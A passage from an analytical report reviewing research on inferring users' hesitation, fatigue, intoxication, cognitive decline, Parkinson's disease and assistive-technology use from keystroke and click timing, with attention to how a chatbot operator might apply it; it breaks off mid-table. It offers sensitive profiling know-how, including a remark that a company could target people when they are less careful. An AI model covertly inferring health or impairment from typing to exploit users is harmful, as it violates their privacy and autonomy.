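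Sellers made smaller price cuts after slow refusals when they saw the buyer's decision times in writing, and also when they could watch the buyer decide after first bargaining without timing information. Buyers decided faster when they knew that sellers could see their timing, but their times still reflected how good the offer was. Deciding faster to hide hesitation makes a person more likely to accept a bad offer or reject a good one.

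Sellers showed little sign of using buyers' timing when they could see it from the beginning but nothing drew their attention to it. Software would have less difficulty using it, since it can check every recorded time. In the theoretical version of the game, a seller facing buyers who cannot disguise their timing earns 0.3125, which is 39 per cent more than the 0.225 earned in the standard game without timing.

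The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. According to *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, buyers and sellers on eBay take hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. People presumably slept, worked and ate during those hours, so researchers can detect the pattern despite long interruptions when they average over many transactions, but that doesn't mean a seller could interpret a single delay.

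### From the laboratory to a chat

In most of these experiments, people made quick decisions about short, simple options, but chat users often have much more to read. At 240 words a minute, reading two 300-word replies takes two and a half minutes. Taking 10 per cent longer than usual adds 15 seconds, more than seven times the difference that Frydman and Krajbich found between easy and conflicted guesses.

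| Source of delay | What the machine-learning papers do about it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Li and colleagues assume that it is constant, and found that failing to subtract it made little difference in their simulations. Echenique and colleagues can estimate a constant delay from the data. Sawarni and colleagues limit the harm from small errors in it. | Reading time that varies unpredictably between people or messages |
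| Message length | Echenique and colleagues suggest including it as a feature in the model. Kaufmann and colleagues grouped texts by length, but timing still did not help. | Difficult short texts, and long ones that people skim |
| Interruptions | Kaufmann and colleagues use only the order of times, which reduces the effect of extreme values. Li and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to filter out inattentive answers. | Telling a distraction from real doubt |
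| Network delay | None of them models it separately. A constant delay would act like constant reading time. | Delays that change from one message to the next |
| Differing thresholds | Kaufmann and colleagues compare each person only with themselves. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same threshold. | A person who becomes more or less cautious over time |

The last assumption matters a great deal for anonymous data. Echenique and colleagues show that if people's thresholds differ, the method's estimate tends towards the lowest threshold in the group instead of a typical one, which leads to wrong interpretations of more cautious people's response times. One answer per person is not enough to estimate everyone's threshold.

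An operator can exclude most of the network delay by measuring time on the user's device, from when a reply finishes appearing to the first key press or click. A model that receives only the times messages reached the server can't do this.

The drift-diffusion model describes a choice between two known options, so it is hard to apply to an ordinary chat message, even with perfect timing data. A user who types a reply is also deciding what to say and how to say it. The model fits better when an AI agent repeatedly asks for permission to carry out similar actions and the user clicks "allow" or "refuse". Each prompt is short, the wording hardly changes and the operator can establish a baseline for each user. None of these studies tested such prompts, and users who habitually click "allow" without reading would give fast answers that are weak evidence of what they want.

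## Fatigue and intoxication

Hesitation over a single question lasts seconds, but tiredness and drunkenness last for hours and affect everything a person types in that time. Because both wear off, the natural way to detect them is to compare a person's current typing with their usual typing. How well this works depends on how large the change is compared with the slowing from other causes.

### Sleep and typing in search logs

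*Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing* (Althoff, Horvitz and colleagues, 2017) was the largest study of real-world sleep and performance at the time. It used ordinary web searches instead of laboratory tests, linking the Bing searches of 31,793 US users to sleep records from their Microsoft wristbands, with the users' agreement. The data covered 18 months and included about 3 million nights of sleep, 69 million keystrokes and 7 million searches with clicks. All the searches came from desktop computers, and only 6 per cent of the users were women.

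The researchers timed keystrokes without special recording software. As someone types, Bing's search box sends the text so far to a server, which suggests ways to complete the query. The researchers treated the time between two such requests as the time for one keystroke if the text differed by exactly one character and no more than two seconds had passed. Network delay changed by less than a millisecond between consecutive requests, so it cancelled out. They measured click time from the search to the first click on a result and discarded times longer than two minutes.

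A slow keystroke may come from a tired person or an awkward key. To separate the two, the researchers modelled each keystroke time as a sum:

keystroke time = constant + effect of the key + effect of the hour + effect of time since waking + effect of last night's sleep + error

For clicks, the researchers replaced the effect of the key with the effects of the result's position on the page and how widely people's clicks vary for the same query. Results further down the page take longer to reach. Almost everyone who types "facebook" wants the same link, but someone with a factual question has to read the results, which takes about two seconds longer on average. The patterns were very similar when the researchers compared only identical queries.

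The table shows the difference between the slowest and fastest points for each factor. The percentages are relative to the average keystroke time (225 milliseconds) and the average click time (9.28 seconds).

| Factor | Keystroke time | Click time |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of the day | 40 ms (18%) | 2.1 s (23%) |
| Time since waking | 42 ms (19%) | 1.6 s (17%) |
| Time in bed the night before | 12 ms (5%) | 0.25 s (3%) |

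Time of day affects people's speed much more than the previous night's sleep does. People were slowest between about 4 and 6 a.m., with early sleepers slowest at about 4 and late sleepers at 6 or 7. A system whose baseline ignored the user's daily rhythm would therefore wrongly attribute ordinary late-evening slowness to a poor night's sleep.

After two consecutive nights with less than six hours in bed, people typed 4.8 per cent more slowly the next day than after two longer nights. After one short night that followed a longer one, the difference was 1.2 per cent. Typing speed took six days to recover from two short nights. However, people who had two short nights averaged another 2.5 in the following week, compared with 0.4 for the others. The six days therefore reflect continued short nights as well as slow recovery.

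These effects are small for any one person. If Ana, the fast typist from the earlier example, slowed by 4.8 per cent, her usual interval of 140 milliseconds would become about 147. Her daily average varies by about 10 milliseconds, so the slowdown from two bad nights would not stand out. Althoff and colleagues could measure the effect because they averaged over millions of keystrokes.

### From counties to drivers

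In a second study, *Psychomotor function measured via online activity predicts motor vehicle fatality risk*, Althoff, Horvitz and White (2018) used the same timing method to compare US counties. They calculated average keystroke times for 2,723 counties from 16.1 billion keystrokes in search logs that Bing routinely keeps under its terms of service. Counties with slower typing had more road deaths per head, with a Spearman correlation of 0.61 (a measure of how closely two rankings agree, where 1 is perfect agreement). Typing speed still significantly predicted road deaths after the researchers controlled for factors including age, income, education, commuting, rural population, short sleep and drinking.

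This result does not show that slow typing identifies a dangerous driver. The typing data are from 2016 and the deaths from 2007 to 2013, and the typists were not necessarily the people who crashed. County averages also do not show how much individuals vary. Suppose typists average 230 milliseconds in one county and 240 in another, with a standard deviation of 40 in both. The difference between the counties would be clear from millions of keystrokes, but a random typist from the slower county would be slower than one from the faster county only 57 per cent of the time.

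The study also compares counties rather than one person's good and bad days, so lasting differences between counties could produce the correlation even if nobody's typing changed with tiredness. The researchers left predicting an individual's accident risk to future work.

### Tiredness in everyday phone use

*Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed 366 first-year doctors in the US, who often work long or irregular hours. The doctors agreed to share typing data through SensorKit, an Apple system that reports typing speed and deletions across the whole phone, but not the text or the name of the app. Watches and fitness bands recorded when the doctors slept. The data covered 45,042 half-hour periods with some typing over two months.

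The researchers compared each doctor's typing speed with that doctor's own average. Typing was fastest about 7.5 hours after waking, at 0.098 standard deviations above average, and had slowed to 0.1 below average by 15.3 hours. The decline appeared at about the same point as in laboratory tests of alertness, where lapses increase after about 15.8 hours awake. This agreement suggests the average pattern is real.

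The difference between the two points is still only a fifth of a standard deviation. If speeds followed a bell curve, about 50 per cent of periods at 15.3 hours and 42 per cent at the fastest point of the day would fall more than 0.1 standard deviations below the person's average. A program that flagged every period this slow would catch half of the tired ones and wrongly flag nearly as large a share of the alert ones. In the real data, more than 40 per cent of periods at the fastest times were also this slow. Fang and colleagues suggest that context explains part of this variation, since a doctor may type a work email more slowly than a text to a friend.

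Averaging helped the preference studies extract information from weak signals, but it helps less here because one tired evening produces little data. The doctors had an average of 123 typing periods each over two months, or about two a day. With months of data, an operator could learn that a user usually slows down after 10 p.m., but would still have trouble telling whether the user was unusually tired on a particular night.

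When someone types may be a better clue to fatigue than how fast they type. *Keying Into Cognition*, a study of people with mood disorders, extracted information about sleep and daily rhythms from phone keyboard use alone. An operator could make a simpler inference from message times. A user who sends messages at 6:30 a.m., throughout the day and again at 1 a.m. has probably been awake for more than 18 hours.

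### Alcohol tests on a phone

*Drunk User Interfaces* (Mariakakis, Parsi and colleagues, 2018) describes an app that estimates blood alcohol from five short phone tasks. The user types, swipes, taps, reacts to prompts and balances, and the app also measures heart rate. In the typing task, the user copies a given sentence, so every test requires similar work.

Fourteen people used the app at various blood alcohol levels over a week, and a machine-learning model estimated those levels from their performance and the phone's sensor data. The estimates differed from breathalyser readings by an average of 0.005 percentage points, one-sixteenth of the 0.08 per cent drink-driving limit in most US states. The correlation between the estimates and the readings was 0.96.

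The model also allowed for each person's learning. People get better at such tasks with practice, so a practised user who has been drinking may do as well as a sober beginner. A sober baseline from the first day would soon be out of date, so an app that relied on it could miss impairment. Fourteen people are too few to show how the app would perform across different ages, body weights and levels of alcohol tolerance.

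Researchers at the South Korean university KAIST and their collaborators argued in *S-ADL* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) that such tasks were too simple. They noted that people with a blood alcohol level of 0.03 to 0.04 per cent often show little loss of coordination, although their attention and planning may already be worse. Someone in this state might copy a sentence normally but struggle to work out a meeting date from a message and write a reply. The researchers therefore used everyday phone activities that require both thought and movement.

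The researchers tested 40 students aged 20 to 32 at three levels of blood alcohol: zero, 0.03 to 0.04 per cent, and 0.07 to 0.08 per cent. They calculated each person's dose from their weight and sex, served soju (a Korean spirit) in 25-millilitre cups and checked the level with a breathalyser. Participants did the activities three times at each level on identical phones. The software calculated 57 measures, including typing speed, errors and the time to complete each task. The researchers trained the model on 39 people and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested it on each person.

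The model distinguished the highest level of intoxication from the two lower ones with 81 per cent accuracy. Two-thirds of the tests were at the lower levels, so always guessing "lower" would have been right 67 per cent of the time. This comparison grouped sober and mildly drunk people together, so the result doesn't show whether the model could detect mild drinking. When the model had to distinguish all three levels, its accuracy was 64 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

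The table shows how well each activity alone separated the highest level from the others. Each figure is the best result from seven machine-learning methods, so it is slightly optimistic.

| Activity | AUC |
|---|---|
| Look up the weather and send it to someone | 0.73 |
| Reply to a text message to arrange a meeting | 0.64 |
| Calculate an amount and transfer it by bank app | 0.59 |
| Save a phone number and call it | 0.59 |
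| Take and delete photos | 0.57 |
| Answer a call | 0.54 |
| All activities together | 0.78 |
| Three computer tests of memory and attention | 0.68 |

The order only partly supports Lee and colleagues' explanation that mental effort makes an activity more informative. Answering a call and managing photos, which require little thought, were the least informative activities. But the bank transfer, one of the most demanding, was no more informative than saving a phone number, and the tests of memory and attention were less informative than the full set of phone activities.

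Typing may be part of the answer. The researchers included typing measures only for the weather and text-message activities. In the two-level model, the most influential measure was the median time between characters during the weather activity. This matters for chatbots because their users compose messages rather than copy them.

The results of *Drunk User Interfaces* can't be compared directly with those from KAIST, although they look much better, because they are given as a numerical error and a correlation rather than the share of correct classifications. The KAIST model also classified people who weren't in its training data, without a sober baseline, whereas the earlier model adjusted for each user's learning.

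### Gait as a comparison

Walking can be stronger evidence of drunkenness than typing, but interpreting it depends even more on a personal baseline. In *A Preliminary Study Using Smartphone Accelerometers to Sense Gait Impairments*, Suffoletto, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) gave 22 people enough vodka to bring their breath alcohol to about 0.20 per cent. They analysed the 17 who had usable walking data from when they were above the legal limit. Each participant wore a phone strapped to the lower back and walked ten steps out and ten back, once before drinking and then every hour for up to seven hours. The most informative measures came from side-to-side movement.

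A model using the phone's motion data from walking identified alcohol levels above 0.08 per cent with 92.5 per cent accuracy. A model without the walking data scored 88.2 per cent, so adding it removed only about a third of the errors. The researchers divided each walk into overlapping one-second segments. If they split these segments at random between training and testing, as the description suggests, they partly tested the model on walks that were also in its training data.

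This accuracy came from a separate model for each person. A general model performed poorly, and the lead researcher said that a phone would first need to measure how its owner walks when sober (Erickson, 2020, *Souped-up smartphones can gauge intoxication by measuring walk*).

*DUI Detection From Gait Using a Multichannel 1DCNN-Attention-BiLSTM Framework* cites accuracies of 70 and 89 per cent from earlier phone studies of gait, but according to Suffoletto and colleagues, the 89 per cent figure came from volunteers whose intoxication was simulated.

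### Prompted tests and passive use

*Drunk User Interfaces*, the KAIST study and the gait study all used prompted tests, in which people perform a set task when asked. The researchers knew when each task began and could keep its difficulty about the same, so alcohol was more likely to be the cause of a slower result. Fang's study of doctors and the search-engine studies used passive measurement, which relies on whatever the person happens to do.

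An assistant would normally have only passive data, from users who write about different subjects, stop to read and switch between devices. An operator could openly offer a prompted test, for example to someone deciding whether to drive home, but a mistake could be dangerous. Most KAIST participants worried more about a test that missed their drinking than about one that wrongly detected it.

There is much less research on passive alcohol detection. *Measurement Properties of Smartphone Approaches to Assess Diet, Alcohol Use*, a 2022 review, found only four studies that measured drinking objectively from passive data. Two used gait, and the other two used phone sensors more broadly.

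*Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, a more recent review, describes a month-long study of young adults with a history of hazardous drinking. Heavy drinking was associated with the time of day, the day of the week, how long the screen was on and how often people pressed keys. The first two reflect when people usually drink rather than how alcohol affects them. A model could do quite well by predicting drunkenness on Saturday nights, but it would be wrong about a nurse working that night.

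A passive study reported by Vice used a similar mixture of clues. The software learned each person's phone habits, and the two best signs of drinking were texts arranging to meet friends and clumsier use of the phone. The researchers checked its conclusions against participants' own reports, which are less reliable than a breathalyser. A chatbot could also pick up plans to meet friends from a conversation, without timing data, and a user's mention that they are on their fourth beer is better evidence of drinking than their typing speed.

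### Telling drink from other causes

The KAIST and gait studies compared people who had been drinking with the same people sober. Neither tested whether its model could distinguish the effects of alcohol from those of illness or a sleepless night, and neither tested cannabis or other drugs. The KAIST study may have mixed the effects of alcohol with those of tiredness, because people presumably reached the highest level after hours of drinking and testing. Stress may also change how people type. *Cognitive Performance Measurements and the Impact of Sleep Quality* (2025) cites several studies that used typing to measure stress or emotion.

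Other data could help to separate the causes, although these studies did not test the following comparisons.

| Cause of slower typing | What might distinguish it from drink | Why this could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | It usually builds up over the day | People often drink late, when they are also tired |
| Illness | It often lasts for days | The first evening may look the same |
| Walking | The phone's motion sensors can detect steps | The assistant may not receive sensor data, and drunk people also walk |
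| One-handed use | Speed changes suddenly when the other hand is busy | The other hand may be holding a drink |
| A difficult message | The delay occurs mainly at difficult words or decisions | Alcohol also makes difficult tasks harder |

One-handed use shows how large the problem is. In the experiment that Viviani and colleagues cite, typing with one thumb instead of two took about 39 per cent more time per word. That is eight times the slowdown after two nights of short sleep in the search-engine study, though the figures come from different devices.

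Corrections are also an unreliable clue. The share of deletions hardly changed with time awake in Fang's study, while error rates were among the most informative measures of alcohol in the KAIST study, so a rise in errors might suggest drink rather than tiredness. But Althoff and colleagues found that backspaces and spelling mistakes followed much the same daily pattern as typing speed, with more noise. Autocorrect can also fix errors before the user deletes them.

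An operator with only timing data could therefore usually conclude that a user was typing worse than normal, but not why. That would be enough for some purposes. A banking app could ask for confirmation of a large transfer whenever a customer typed unusually slowly, whether the customer was drunk, ill or carrying shopping. A company that wanted to approach people when they were less careful would not need to know the cause either.

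## Cognitive impairment and motor disability

Unlike tiredness and alcohol, Parkinson's disease and early dementia affect a person's typing for years, so a baseline recorded from that person may already include the effect. Most studies of these conditions therefore compare patients with healthy people. Many report high accuracy, but accuracy tends to fall on everyday typing.

### What the main meta-analysis combined

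*Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline* (Alfalahi, Khandoker and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 studies published between 2014 and March 2022. Twenty-five were on Parkinson's disease, ten on psychiatric conditions, and six on early Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. Mild cognitive impairment is a loss of memory or thinking ability beyond normal ageing in someone who can still manage daily life.

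Across the three groups, 25 studies reported enough data for the researchers to combine their results. The table gives the averages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Condition | Models found | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 29 | 0.86 (0.82–0.90) | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) | 0.85 (0.83–0.88) |
| Mild cognitive impairment and early Alzheimer's | 10 | 0.85 (0.74–0.96) | 0.82 (0.70–0.94) | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
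| Psychiatric conditions | 4 | 0.83 (0.65–1.00) | 0.87 (0.80–0.93) | 0.90 (0.82–0.97) |

Based on the Parkinson's figures, a test of 100 patients and 100 healthy people would correctly identify 86 of the patients and wrongly flag 17 of the healthy people.

Results vary widely between the studies behind these averages. Researchers measure this variation with I², the share of it that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. For Parkinson's disease, I² was 79 per cent for sensitivity and 83 per cent for specificity, and for cognitive impairment it was 50 and 88 per cent. Alfalahi and colleagues caution against reading too much into the averages.

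The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because the researchers counted each model as independent evidence, even when one study built several models from the same patients. Four of the 41 studies also analysed the same 42 patients and 43 controls, so agreement among those four is weaker evidence than it appears.

Many of the studies didn't measure typing. Some asked people to tap a screen as fast as they could, and others added tests of voice, balance and walking. A chatbot that receives only typing would have none of this information.

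Age differences between patients and controls are another problem, because older people tend to type more slowly and a model could score well by detecting age. The review's criteria required controls of similar age to the patients, but one included study compared eight patients averaging 60 years old with eight controls averaging 24. In a much larger one, the averages were 60 and 47.

Alfalahi and colleagues also compared typing recorded in clinics with typing recorded in daily life, pooling all the diseases. The AUC was 0.89 in clinics and 0.82 outside them. Sensitivity was the same (0.85), but specificity fell from 0.87 to 0.79, so the share of healthy people wrongly flagged rose from 13 to 21 per cent. People at home type in short, irregular bursts, and their mood, surroundings and the time of day affect their typing. An assistant's operator would have typing data from daily life.

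### Mild cognitive impairment

A more recent study reported almost perfect detection from everyday typing. Park (2024), in *Discriminant Power of Smartphone-Derived Keystroke Dynamics for Mild Cognitive Impairment*, recruited 47 people with mild cognitive impairment and 64 healthy people from senior and day-care centres in two South Korean cities. Both groups averaged about 75 years old and had similar education and typing experience. Participants installed a phone keyboard that recorded timing, got used to it for a week and then typed normally for a month.

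The patients' average flight time was 1,352 milliseconds, compared with 623 for the healthy controls. Their hold times were also longer, at 185 milliseconds compared with 109. A flight-time cut-off of 884 milliseconds correctly classified 46 of the 47 patients (a sensitivity of 97.9 per cent) and 62 of the 64 controls (a specificity of 96.9 per cent). The AUC was 0.997, compared with 0.83 in the same people for the Korean version of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a standard screening test.

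Park chose the cut-off that best separated these participants and then reported its accuracy on the same people. A cut-off chosen this way is usually less accurate on a new group. However, this can't explain the high AUC, because the AUC doesn't depend on any one cut-off.

The groups' flight times differed by about 3.9 standard deviations, which is surprisingly large given that their MoCA scores differed by only 1.4. The two groups were equally fast at a dexterity test that involves fitting pegs into holes, and Park concludes that poor working memory, rather than clumsy fingers, slowed the patients' typing. Poor working memory could explain long gaps between keys, but it less naturally explains why patients held each key down 70 per cent longer. Other differences between the groups, such as in their phones or the kind of messages they wrote, might have contributed.

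The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It reports typing sessions from all 64 controls but only 35 patients, while the accuracy figures are for 47 patients. A sensitivity of 97.9 per cent is impossible with 35 patients, because missing one would give 97.1 per cent and missing none would give 100. The specificity for flight time is 96.9 per cent in one place and 94.7 in another. The sensitivity and specificity for the MoCA appear to be swapped, since the stated sensitivity of 93.8 per cent matches 60 of the 64 healthy people and the stated specificity of 53.2 per cent matches 25 of the 47 patients. These inconsistencies don't prove that the main finding is wrong, but it should be tested in a new study with more people and a cut-off fixed in advance before anyone relies on it.

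Holmes, Tripathi and colleagues (2022), in *A novel framework to estimate cognitive impairment via finger interaction*, found a much weaker connection. They tested 77 people in the United States, 38 of whom had cognitive impairment. During a clinic visit, participants copied a passage and described a picture on a laptop, then copied another passage and answered questions on a phone. A machine-learning model estimated each person's MoCA score from their typing, and the researchers tested it only on people whose data they had not used to train it. The correlation between the estimates and the real scores was 0.48.

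Park's flight times correlated with MoCA scores at −0.49, almost the same strength as the correlation in the other study. But only Park found that typing could almost perfectly separate people with a diagnosis from people without one.

Holmes and colleagues also combined items from several standard tests into scores for nine mental abilities. Typing predicted four of them to some degree, with the following correlations:

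- 0.55 for non-verbal memory
- 0.50 for verbal memory
- 0.42 for executive function, which includes planning and problem-solving
- 0.30 for language

The same model did not usefully predict the other five, including attention and visuospatial ability. Even the strongest of these correlations leaves about 70 per cent of the variation unexplained. Besides timing, the model used word length, punctuation and corrections, and the language features were among the more important ones. Several of the researchers worked for nQ Medical, whose software recorded the typing.

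In *Multimodal passive smartphone sensing in older adults*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected data for longer but from far fewer people. Their app recorded up to six months of ordinary phone use by 21 adults with an average age of 76. Seventeen were cognitively normal, three possibly had mild cognitive impairment and one possibly had dementia. Each participant typed an average of about 130 words a day in a little over six minutes, a small sample compared with what a regular chatbot user might produce.

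People with better working memory and better recall of a story typed faster. Some of the other links were harder to interpret. Participants who could name more animals took longer to press delete after typing a character, but those who were better at naming objects from a spoken description had fewer very long delays before deleting. Both tests involve finding words, so one would expect higher scores on either to be linked to delays in the same direction.

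In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Shen and colleagues compared 145 measures of phone use with six test scores, using 870 statistical models. They corrected for the number of comparisons, but only four people had a possible impairment, so the results provide little evidence about whether phone use can help detect one.

### Mood disorders and multiple sclerosis

Depression and bipolar disorder can impair memory and attention in much younger people. In *Predicting Cognitive Functioning in Mood Disorders through Smartphone Typing Dynamics*, Ning, Estabrook and colleagues (2025) studied 127 people with and without mood disorders for about 28 days. Participants used BiAffect, a phone keyboard that records the phone's movement and the timing of key presses. They also took cognitive tests on two visits at least two weeks apart.

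Dolan (2025), in *Typing patterns on smartphones offer clues to cognitive health, new research suggests*, reports that slower typing predicted lower scores on tests of attention, working memory and mental flexibility among healthy participants. Typing accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in their scores at the second visit. The link was much weaker in people with mood disorders. A tool meant for these patients might therefore work poorly if it was developed on healthy volunteers.

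Typing predicted results on another test, Trail Making Test Part B, equally well in both groups. The test requires connecting numbers and letters in alternating order as fast as possible. Slower typists took longer to finish, and the link was stronger in people with more severe depressive symptoms. People who typed more often also took longer, although among healthy participants frequent typing went with better scores on the first set of tests. How often someone types is therefore a poor guide to their thinking ability in general.

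These findings build on a smaller study by Ross, Demos and colleagues (2021), *Naturalistic smartphone keyboard typing reflects processing speed and executive function*, in which 11 people with bipolar disorder and 8 without it took a phone version of the trail-making test daily during two periods. In *Assessment of cognitive function in bipolar disorder with passive smartphone keystroke metadata*, from the same research programme, 18 people with bipolar disorder typed more irregularly than 12 healthy people, by 1.28 standard deviations. If irregularity followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, this difference would give an AUC of about 0.82. The patients also timed their moves less regularly in a planning puzzle.

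Comparing a patient's typing speed with their own average can mislead when used to track changes in their thinking. In *Keying Into Cognition*, people with mood disorders who typed more slowly than their own average tended to do better than usual on the trail-making test, so software that treated every slowdown as a decline would have got the direction wrong. The effect was small. One possible explanation is that people who are rushing make more mistakes, and correcting them takes time in the test, but the researchers could not check this because their model had no clear measure of typing errors.

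In multiple sclerosis, a disease of the brain and spinal cord, typing evidence relates more to severity than to diagnosis. The study of 102 patients described earlier found weak to moderate correlations. Press-to-press intervals accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation in mental speed, and hold time for about 8 per cent. According to Shen and colleagues, research has also linked slower typing to poorer attention and executive function in the disease. A doctor could perhaps use typing measures to monitor a diagnosed patient between appointments, but they couldn't establish that a slow typist with no known diagnosis has multiple sclerosis.

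### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease gradually destroys nerve cells that help control movement, causing slowness, stiffness and tremor. A finger that lifts slowly holds the key down longer, and uneven movement makes hold times vary from key to key. Alfalahi and colleagues report that patients have longer and more variable hold times than healthy people and press the screen less firmly. Slowness and stiffness in the dominant hand are easier to estimate from typing than tremor is.

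Researchers have concentrated on hold time because it depends less on typing skill than flight time does. Practice helps typists find the next key sooner, but they have less control over how long they hold it down, which is only a few hundredths of a second. Flight time is also less reliable for diagnosis. In the Parkinson's study described earlier, simple averages of flight time did not separate patients from controls.

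Giancardo and colleagues (2016), in *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease*, tested 42 patients and 43 healthy people. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease*, they recruited them through two specialist units in Madrid. Participants typed whatever they liked for about five minutes on a standard keyboard in a clinic. The software worked in four steps:

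1. It divided the typing into 90-second windows.
2. For each window, it calculated how hold times varied and how often they fell into each range.
3. It gave these figures to 200 regression models, which each estimated the degree of impairment, and took the median estimate.
4. It averaged the medians from all the windows into one score for the session.

The AUC was about 0.8. Patients and controls still differed significantly after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and typing speed, so the score did not just measure slow typing. *Backspace as a Natural Experiment* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that the two groups did not differ significantly in age, sex or education, which makes the comparison less confounded than many in the meta-analysis.

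A much simpler measure did at least as well on the same people. Milne and colleagues averaged the size of the change from each hold time to the next. For hold times of 95, 90, 90 and 95 milliseconds, the changes are 5, 0 and 5, which average 3.3. For hold times of 95, 130, 80 and 115, they are 35, 50 and 35, which average 40. The mean hold time is only 14 per cent higher in the second case, but the average change is 12 times as high. This measure alone gave an AUC of 0.85. Any website that receives key events could calculate the average change in a few lines of code.

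Some later results are even higher. Gu, Ma and colleagues (2022) report an AUC of 0.95 for a neural network that analysed touchscreen typing from 102 people. They tested it on each person after training it on all the others. The network could therefore classify new people from the same dataset, but people in a single dataset usually do the same task and are recorded in the same way.

### Testing on a different group

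In *Cross-dataset Multivariate Time-series Model for Parkinson's Diagnosis via Keyboard Dynamics*, Francesconi, Cappetta and colleagues (2025) used four public datasets to test whether a model trained on some groups of people would work on another.

| Dataset | People (with Parkinson's) | Typing task | Use in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online English | 230 (100) | Copying set sentences outside a clinic | First stage of training |
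| Tappy | 103 (57) | Everyday typing on their own computers | Alternative first stage |
| neuroQWERTY (from Giancardo and colleagues) | 85 (42) | Free typing in a clinic | Second stage of training |
| TyPD | 33 (18) | Copying set text on a phone in a clinic | Final test |

The researchers compared eight kinds of neural network. The best, trained on Online English and then neuroQWERTY, reached an AUC of 0.91 on the 33 people in the final test. This is better evidence than a test within one dataset, because the people, the device and part of the training task were different.

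But 0.91 was the highest of eight results, and the lowest was 0.73. The final group was also very small, with 18 patients and 15 controls, so a rough 95 per cent interval around an AUC of 0.91 runs from about 0.81 to nearly 1. Participants copied set text, which removes much of the variation that comes from deciding what to write.

The results for everyday typing were far worse. When Francesconi and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the Tappy data, AUCs ranged from 0.46 to 0.71, depending on the network and how they balanced the numbers of patients and controls. Several networks were no better than guessing. An earlier team had reported 90 per cent accuracy on the same dataset with a different method, which suggests that the choice of method and test can change the apparent result considerably.

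Training first on Tappy also gave poor results when networks were then trained to classify other people. Networks trained on Tappy and then on neuroQWERTY scored between 0.38 and 0.67 on neuroQWERTY, while those that started with Online English scored between 0.75 and 0.89. The researchers suggest that this is because everyday typing contains more distractions and the Tappy group was smaller.

A chatbot user's typing is more like the typing recorded in Tappy than like a copying exercise in a clinic. An operator would have advantages over the researchers, including many more users and perhaps years of data on each. But to train a model, it would first need to know which users have Parkinson's disease, and people don't normally give a chatbot their medical records.

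### Search logs

Search queries can partly make up for the lack of medical records, because people reveal information about their health in them. White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz (2018) used the logs of about 31 million Bing users in *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals*. They labelled users as having Parkinson's disease if those users had disclosed their own diagnosis in a query. They then used a classifier to look for differences between these users and others.

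When the researchers set the classifier to flag 1 per cent of the users without such a label, it found 42 per cent of the labelled users. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it found 34.6 per cent. The clinic studies could not measure a rate that low, because one mistake among 43 controls is already 2.3 per cent. Among 31 million healthy users, a rate of 0.1 per cent would still produce about 31,000 false alarms.

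The classifier used the content of queries as well as timing, so these figures do not show what timing alone can reveal. Someone who notices a shaking hand may search for "hand tremor" long before their typing could reveal it. The labels are also uncertain, because a person might report a relative's diagnosis in the first person, and many people with the disease never mention it in a search.

Two studies from 2019 came closer to isolating behaviour. White and Horvitz looked for hand tremor in search users' cursor movements. Youngmann and colleagues took a classifier that ignored the text of queries and applied it to web users at higher and lower risk of Parkinson's disease. Such methods don't use worried users' descriptions of their symptoms, but a faulty mouse, cold hands or too much coffee can also make a cursor shaky.

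### The medical case for passive screening

Doctors usually diagnose Parkinson's disease from its physical symptoms. According to Alfalahi and colleagues, these appear only after a patient has lost at least half of the affected nerve cells. Software that detected a change in typing before then could prompt someone to see a doctor sooner. It would cost little, require no appointments and collect data almost every day, while a clinic may see a patient once or twice a year. Park makes a similar argument for mild cognitive impairment. One of the BiAffect researchers told Dolan that he hopes to warn patients of an approaching depressive or manic episode.

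Accuracy is lowest early in the disease, though, when screening would be most useful. In the meta-analysis, AUC rose with the number of years since diagnosis and was lower for newly diagnosed, untreated patients than for those already taking medication. People who don't yet have a diagnosis are presumably even harder to identify.

The typing studies also compared known patients with healthy people, which is easier than screening the public. A real screening programme would include people with arthritis, an old wrist injury or a stroke, and many who have never typed quickly. According to Alfalahi and colleagues, existing models cannot distinguish between diseases with similar symptoms. To show that screening works, researchers would need to record the typing of people without a diagnosis, follow them for years and see who became ill.

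Monitoring patients who already have a diagnosis looks more practical. Their condition is known, they can agree to the monitoring, and the software can compare each week's data with the last. One study in the review, by Matarazzo and colleagues, followed 30 people with Parkinson's disease and 29 without it for six months and had promising results in detecting whether patients responded to levodopa, a common Parkinson's drug. Doctors might then adjust the dose sooner for a patient whose medicine had stopped working well.

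Even willing participants can be hard to monitor. Three of the 21 people in Shen and colleagues' study left early, two of them because of technical problems with the app. Two others typed too little for the researchers to analyse their timing in full, probably because they dictated instead. People with severe cognitive decline may hardly use a phone. A system trained only on regular typists would therefore have little data on some of the people who most need help.

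### Assistive technology

People with some disabilities enter text or move around a page in distinctive ways, so an observer doesn't need to interpret small differences in timing. Besides the pointer data mentioned earlier, key presses and clicks can suggest that someone uses assistive technology.

A switch device, which lets someone who can make only one reliable movement choose letters from an on-screen grid, can produce a clear timing pattern. The software highlights each row in turn until the user presses the switch, then highlights each letter in that row until the user presses it again. If the highlight moves once a second, a letter in the third row and fourth column takes about seven seconds, and one in the second row and first column takes about three. The intervals between letters would therefore cluster around whole seconds, unlike those of someone typing by hand. A few sentences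 could be enough for an AI system to detect this.

Other tools leave patterns with more possible explanations.

| Input method | What a page might receive | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Screen reader, which reads the page aloud | Clicks on buttons with no pointer movement before them | A sighted person who prefers keyboard shortcuts, or an automated program |
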